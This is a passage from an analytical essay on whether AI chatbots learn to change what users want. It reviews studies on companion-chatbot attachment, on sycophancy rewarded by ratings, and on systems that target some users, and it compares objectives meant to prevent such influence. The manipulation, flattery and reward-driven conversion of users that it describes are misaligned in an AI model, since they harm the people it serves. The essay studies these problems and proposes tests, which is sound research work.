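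People's enjoyment and their attachment moved in opposite directions. At first, users found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4. Users of every version became sadder over the month about ending their conversations, mainly because of a rise in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. This increase was steeper for users of relationship-seeking versions, who after four weeks were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for their answers at the start. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

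Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of users as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Random ups and downs would put many people in that group, so the comparison between versions is better evidence than the share itself. About one more person fell into the group for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Users' emotional and social health was no better with the relationship-seeking versions.

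The result means that a designer's choice of reward signal matters a great deal. If a company trained a system on users' ratings of each conversation, the extra reward for seeking a relationship would shrink over time, but it might grow if the company trained on how often users came back.

Not every chatbot makes people attached to it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 118 people had seven five-minute chats with a chatbot called Mitsuku and didn't regard it as a friend at the end. The paper also reports a link between longer use of AI chatbots and loneliness, but the link alone doesn't show whether chatbots cause loneliness or lonely people use them more.

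### Fixed tastes and changed beliefs

People may have liked flattery all along, which would explain much of this evidence without any change in their preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people exchange three messages with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without telling them which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, often saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Nine short exchanges are unlikely to have created that preference.

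If people already liked flattery, training on ratings would produce it even if no one's reward function changed. The problem would then be that ratings are a poor measure of what people want, and a designer might solve it with better feedback, such as ratings given after people see how the advice turned out. Because this explanation fits the GPT-4o update and most of Williams and colleagues' results, these cases provide little evidence that systems learn to change people's preferences, though the behaviour may still be harmful.

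The sceptic could also say that the persuasion experiments changed people's beliefs rather than their preferences. A man who wants cheaper housing may turn against rent control after reading ten facts about it but still want cheaper housing. Someone who becomes more certain that they were right in a quarrel may care about the friendship as much as before.

This objection depends on how a reward function is defined. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in the cognitive state, so by their definition persuasion has changed the man's reward function, at least for a while. On a narrower definition it hasn't, and the remedy is to stop the system from misleading him. Researchers could test which description fits better by correcting any false or one-sided claims afterwards. If his evaluation returns to what it was, the system mainly changed his beliefs.

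The results on companionship are harder to explain in either of these ways. If people had merely discovered that they enjoyed the chatbot's company, like the woman who discovered thrillers, we would expect them to like it more over time. Instead, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing while attachment grew. But the evidence that people came to want companionship more is what they said on the day the experiment ended about what they intended to do. They might have lost interest a month later.

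None of these experiments tests all four claims about the same system. In the studies with real people, the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour through instructions or by adjusting the model. In the studies where training determined the behaviour, the users were simulated. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a deployed system has learned to change what people want. Confidence that this won't happen is much less reasonable, because the capacity to do it is well established and training on real users' ratings has already rewarded flattery.

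### A study that would decide the matter

To settle the question, researchers would need to train a chatbot on real people and test whether it learned to change them. They could train two copies of the same chatbot on the same number of ratings. One would learn from people who keep using it for months, with the total of their ratings as its objective. The other would learn from ratings that each come from a different person, who has only one conversation with it. Only the first copy could raise its later ratings by changing people.

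The researchers would then assign new people at random to use one of the copies for three months or to go without a chatbot. Before, immediately after and six months after this period, they would measure three things:

- what people choose when the choice has real consequences, such as how to spend money or a free evening;
- what they believe about the relevant facts;
- how they would feel about coming to want different things, which allows the earlier self to judge the change.

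At the last stage, half of the people would also hear corrections to anything misleading that the chatbot had told them. The possible results have different meanings:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Preferences develop in the same way in all the groups | the chatbots have no noticeable effect on preferences |
| Both chatbots change people equally, compared with having none | the change is a side effect of using a chatbot |
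| The chatbot trained on returning users changes people more, in ways that raise its ratings | training found influence that pays off later |
| The differences disappear within six months | the change doesn't last |
| The differences disappear after the corrections | the change was mainly one of belief |

The study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, like those in the three-week study. It would need about 1,570 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size.

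Even a study of that size could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If a chatbot changed 2 per cent of its users by a full standard deviation and left the rest alone, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that shift by comparing averages would take about 39,000 people in each group. The researchers would do better to also read the conversations and check whether the chatbot treats some kinds of people differently.

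Williams and colleagues avoided using real users partly because of the ethics of exposing people to a chatbot that might learn to harm them, and partly because of the cost. Researchers could limit the risk by choosing mild subjects such as music or hobbies, telling people in advance that their tastes might change, and monitoring the conversations. A company that already tests new versions of its chatbot on some users could do part of the study with little extra effort, by measuring those users' preferences as well as their ratings. For the group without a chatbot, it would need volunteers willing to stop using theirs, as people gave up Facebook for the 2018 experiment.

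## Whether every objective must either permit manipulation or forbid help

If a study like that found that a chatbot had learned to change people, developers could try training it on a better objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidates and concluded that none is good enough, because each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. At one point they also say that the trade-offs seem "inherent to choosing any objective", but their examples support this broader claim much less well than their conclusion about the eight.

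### Eight objectives on three examples

The table gives the best policy for each objective when the system plans three steps and carries out the whole plan. Bob starts out natural, Diana starts out tired, and the person in the last column starts in the original state. In that column, both selves score influence 5 points below doing nothing, but the changed self scores everything 20 points higher.

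| Objective | Showing Bob the content | Nudging Diana | Influence that both selves reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | always | always | at the first two steps |
| Final reward | always | always | at the last step |
| Initial reward | never | never | never |
| Natural shifts reward | never | never | never |
| Constrained real-time reward | never | never | never |
| Myopic reward | never | never | never |
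| Privileged reward, using the starting self | never | never | never |
| Privileged reward, using the other self | always | always | never |
| ParetoUD | never | never | never |

Bob and Diana get the same treatment throughout because their numbers are the same. In the last column, only real-time reward and final reward give the wrong result, because only they let the system gain by changing which self gives the scores.

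If Bob starts out influenced, only three objectives still rule out showing him the content: constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD, and privileged reward based on natural Bob's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues are inconsistent about the horizon at which real-time reward favours influencing Bob. Their main text correctly gives three steps, but their table of horizon effects lists influence as best for Bob at every horizon. Their table for systems that replan puts the switch to influence at two steps for Bob and three for Diana, although the two cases have identical rewards.

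They also rated the best policies in five examples, adding the clickbait reader, the water drinker and Derek to Bob and Diana. Six of the objectives lead to at least one policy that they consider undesirable. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD lead to none. The objection to those two is that they forbid too much. The five examples hardly test this objection, because doing nothing is rarely a bad outcome in them. The delirious patient, who gets no medicine under either objective, is a better test.

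### What the counterexamples prove

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as "proofs of existence of failure cases". One such case, however artificial, is enough to refute the claim that an objective always works, but we can't infer anything from it about objectives that aren't on the list.

A designer can always write an objective that fits these examples, so the claim that every objective fails on them is false if taken literally. The interesting question is whether a rule written in advance can also work for people and situations nobody has thought of.

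The unidentifiability argument rules out an objective that forbids manipulation but permits help if that objective ignores facts such as consent and deception. It does not rule out one that takes such facts into account.

With Bob's numbers, every policy except inaction gives natural Bob a lower total than inaction does, so under any objective the system must either do nothing or leave some self worse off by that self's own scores. This version of the trade-off follows almost directly from the definitions. However, giving the patient his medicine also leaves a self worse off by its own scores, and few people would call that manipulation.

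Counterexamples also don't show how often an objective fails. As a rough illustration, suppose we draw the four scores in Bob's table at random from the same bell curve and keep only cases where natural Bob would rather be left alone. Over a very long horizon, a system maximising real-time reward would still influence him in about 40 per cent of them. That share would approach 100 per cent if influenced Bob's scores tended to be much higher than natural Bob's, and zero if they tended to be much lower. We would have to measure how users' evaluations change to learn which case is closest to a real feed.

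### Results from 2025 and 2026

A general impossibility theorem would list conditions that any acceptable objective should meet and prove that no objective meets them all. Researchers have proved theorems of this kind about combining different people's preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies methods that fit one reward function to many people's preferences by minimising a measure of error, called a loss. It proves that a class of these methods, including the one that uses the loss corresponding to the Boltzmann formula, can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement to rank one option above another when everyone prefers it. A violation can occur with only three people, and allowing the reward function to be a polynomial of any fixed degree doesn't prevent it.

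*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) links the existence of a reward model to voting cycles. No reward function can match a cycle like the one among the three working Taylors, because it would have to score a career higher than that same career. The paper also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

Both results assume a fixed set of voters, but an assistant that can turn Taylor into a cook is choosing who votes. There doesn't seem to be a published theorem showing that every reasonable objective fails in that situation, though one may exist, since the relevant work is scattered across economics, philosophy and computer science.

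It also seems that no objective has been proven to prevent manipulation while still permitting help. Kanwal and Tran offer constructive alignment as an advance on ParetoUD, which they think makes alignment trivial because inaction always satisfies it. They overstate the problem, because ParetoUD's efficiency condition rules out inaction in cases like Taylor's, but they are right that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction.

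Kanwal and Tran's limit on total influence doesn't distinguish the patient's case from Bob's. Suppose the distance between the patient's delirious and lucid preferences is 1, and the distance between the two Bobs is also 1. Ten doses then use 10 units of the influence allowance, as do ten showings of conspiracy content. An allowance of 10 permits both, and an allowance of 9 permits neither in full. Kanwal and Tran's limit on false beliefs could separate the two cases, but they present only a sketch and don't prove that their limits work together. A designer who sets the limits too loosely or too strictly still faces the original trade-off.

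### Committing to a plan or replanning

A horizon of three steps can mean that the interaction ends after three steps, or that it continues and the system always plans three steps ahead. In the table above, the system makes one plan and follows it to the end. A system that replans takes only the first action of each plan, then makes a new plan from the situation it has reached. A feed that someone uses for years is closer to a system that replans.

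Replanning changes some of the results:

| Case, looking three steps ahead | Follows one plan | Replans at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob starts influenced, natural shifts reward | shows the content once | keeps showing it |
| Both selves reject influence, real-time reward | influences twice, then stops | never stops |
| Both selves reject influence, final reward | influences at the last step | never influences |

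Under final reward, the best plan is always to influence the person at the last step, so that the changed self gives its high scores to the two earlier steps of inaction. A system that keeps replanning makes this same plan each time and never reaches the last step, so it never influences the person. If it looks only one step ahead, though, every step is the last one, and it influences the person every time.

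Under real-time reward, the agent instead keeps delaying when it stops, because it plans to influence the reward function now and stop at the end, which it never reaches.

Planning less far ahead can protect Bob well beyond the planning horizon. A replanning system that maximises real-time reward and looks two steps ahead never shows natural Bob the content, even if he uses it for decades. But if a friend converts him, the same system will keep him converted. So a developer who tests short, complete conversations may misjudge how the system behaves with returning users.

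Replanning doesn't change the results for constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD in these three examples. Both still forbid all influence, so neither becomes more helpful to the patient.

### A different objective for each domain

A designer could give up on a general formula and choose an objective for each kind of work:

- A maths tutor could pursue the goals a pupil sets at the start, with tests to check her progress. It could then make her fonder of algebra.
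- A therapy chatbot could work towards aims that the patient and a clinician agree on and review during treatment, instead of relying on the patient's initial preferences alone.
- A news feed could serve readers' current interests while keeping their political views close to what they would have been without it.

Each of these has a drawback. If the pupil's goals don't mention anxiety, the tutor might improve her results by making her afraid of failing. The therapy chatbot needs a clinician's time, which limits how many people it can treat. The feed's rule would forbid an accurate report that changed a reader's mind about a politician, so the designer would have to make an exception for accurate information and decide what qualifies.

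A single conversation with a general assistant can span several domains. A man might ask about layoffs in his industry, mention that worry keeps him awake, and then ask whether he should retrain. If the rules for therapy allow more influence than the rules for news, a system could gain by steering conversations towards people's worries. So which rules apply has to depend on something the system can't steer.

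*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests dividing cases by how sensitive the information is. An assistant could often adapt freely to a user's preferred tone, format or length of reply. Using health information, political or religious inferences, or predictions about someone's emotional state would require stronger consent and stricter limits. This is practical because an assistant can learn that someone likes short answers without anyone deciding which of their selves has authority. But Kirk and colleagues' experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots suggests that tone may not be as harmless as it looks.

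To find out where domain-specific objectives would work, researchers could ask people to judge the same outcomes before and after using a system, and compare their answers with those of similar people who never used it. If all three sets of judgements agreed about tutoring but not about news, a designer could choose an objective for a tutoring system with some confidence and be much more careful with a news feed.

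### Combining objectives

Mixing objectives might let one make up for the weaknesses of another. Suppose a designer gives real-time reward a weight of 0.6 and initial reward a weight of 0.4. Over ten steps, leaving natural Bob alone scores 100, and always showing him the content scores

0.6 × 800 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 80,

so the system leaves him alone. Over twenty steps, leaving him alone scores 200 and always showing him the content scores

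0.6 × 1,800 − 0.4 × 2,000 = 280,

so the system converts him. The designer changed only the horizon. A mixture that behaves well in short tests can therefore fail in longer use.

Giving earlier preferences more weight also has a drawback. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the population did worse the more strongly the AI held to people's past preferences. The paper suggests that quickly updating the AI's picture of its users may offset this. That seems right for someone whose tastes are changing for their own reasons, but with influenced Bob, quick updating would only help the system keep him as he is.

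A designer can also combine an objective with fixed limits, such as a ban on deception. Under that ban, no amount of later enjoyment can justify deceiving Bob, and the designer doesn't have to put a number on honesty. But the system can't make exceptions. Some carers tell a man with dementia that his late wife is out shopping, to spare him from grieving for her again. An assistant under the ban couldn't do that even if his family, and he himself at an earlier stage, had asked for it.

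The best evidence for a particular mixture would be that its weights and limits gave acceptable results in cases the designer hadn't seen when choosing them. If the designer has to adjust the weights for each new case, the designer is judging the cases in some other way and fitting the weights to those judgments.

### Staying uncertain about the objective

A designer who can't decide between two objectives could give each a probability of being right. If nothing more can be learned, the arithmetic is the same as for a mixture. But unlike the weights in a mixture, probabilities can change with new information, so the system may have a reason to wait.

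Suppose the delirious patient's treatment lasts ten steps, and his doctors consider real-time reward and initial reward equally likely to be right. Real-time reward favours treating him, and initial reward favours respecting his refusal. They expect to find out after the first step whether he left instructions while he was lucid, and they will let those instructions decide. With Bob's numbers, the options have these expected scores:

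| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Treat him throughout | −100 |
| Never treat him | 100 |
| Treat him at once, then follow his instructions | 395 |
| Wait one step, then follow his instructions | 405 |

Most of the benefit comes from looking for the instructions, and waiting adds a little more. If a missed dose did lasting damage, treating him at once would probably be better.

This works because the doctors can discover something relevant to which self should decide. It's much less clear what observation would settle this for Bob. More data on his clicks would show what each Bob wants, which the designer already knows.

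*Moral Change or Noise?* proposes something similar for people whose moral preferences may not yet be well formed. Developers could keep presenting them with new scenarios and align the AI with the preferences they eventually form. But answering many questions can itself change what people think, and the preferences they settle on might partly depend on which scenarios the developers chose. Researchers could check this by giving similar people different sets of scenarios. If their answers converged, that would be a good reason to wait for preferences to settle, but if the answers depended on the set, waiting would only hide the developers' influence.

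### Acceptable conduct instead of an optimum

Teachers, doctors and friends often change people without a theory of which self's preferences should count. This gives Carroll and colleagues some hope that AI assistants might learn to make trade-offs that people find acceptable, though they think it may be impossible to define the best behaviour towards someone whose preferences change. Similarly, proofs that no voting system is perfect haven't stopped societies from holding elections that most people accept.

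For Diana's trainer, acceptable conduct might mean telling the truth, nudging her only because she asked it to, and stopping when she says so. Many policies meet these conditions, and the designer doesn't need to prove that any of them is best.

Training still needs something to maximise, and a system that maximises a score within a set of rules tends to go to the limits of those rules. Suppose the trainer maximises real-time reward over ten steps and may nudge Diana at most five times. Its best plan is to leave her alone for five steps and then nudge her at each of the last five, for a total of 350 compared with 100 for leaving her alone throughout. It would therefore use all five nudges, even though the designer may have meant five as a rare maximum. With a limit of two, it wouldn't nudge her at all, because two nudges would reduce the total to 80. One remedy is to train the system to imitate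 good trainers instead of maximising Diana's scores, though it would then be unlikely to do much better than they do.

People also disagree about what conduct is acceptable. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, some because they wanted people to make their own decisions and others because they worried about bias. The other 82 per cent would not necessarily welcome influence, since some may not have mentioned the subject. Of those who complained of bias, some objected to a Western or white male viewpoint and others to a "woke" one, so people would disagree about what a rule requiring a neutral feed meant. Some respondents also allowed exceptions for behaviour that a user had expressly asked for, which fits Diana's arrangement with her trainer.

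This approach is promising only if people's views about conduct are more stable than their views about outcomes. Researchers could test this by showing people transcripts of an assistant's conversations, once before they start using it and again after several months of use. Each time, they would ask whether the assistant had behaved acceptably and, separately, whether the user in the transcript had ended up better off. If people changed their minds about the outcomes but not about the conduct, designers would have a standard that the system couldn't easily shift. If people came to accept flattery and pressure they had first rejected, judging by conduct would have the same problem as judging by preferences, and designers would need judgments from people who hadn't used the system.
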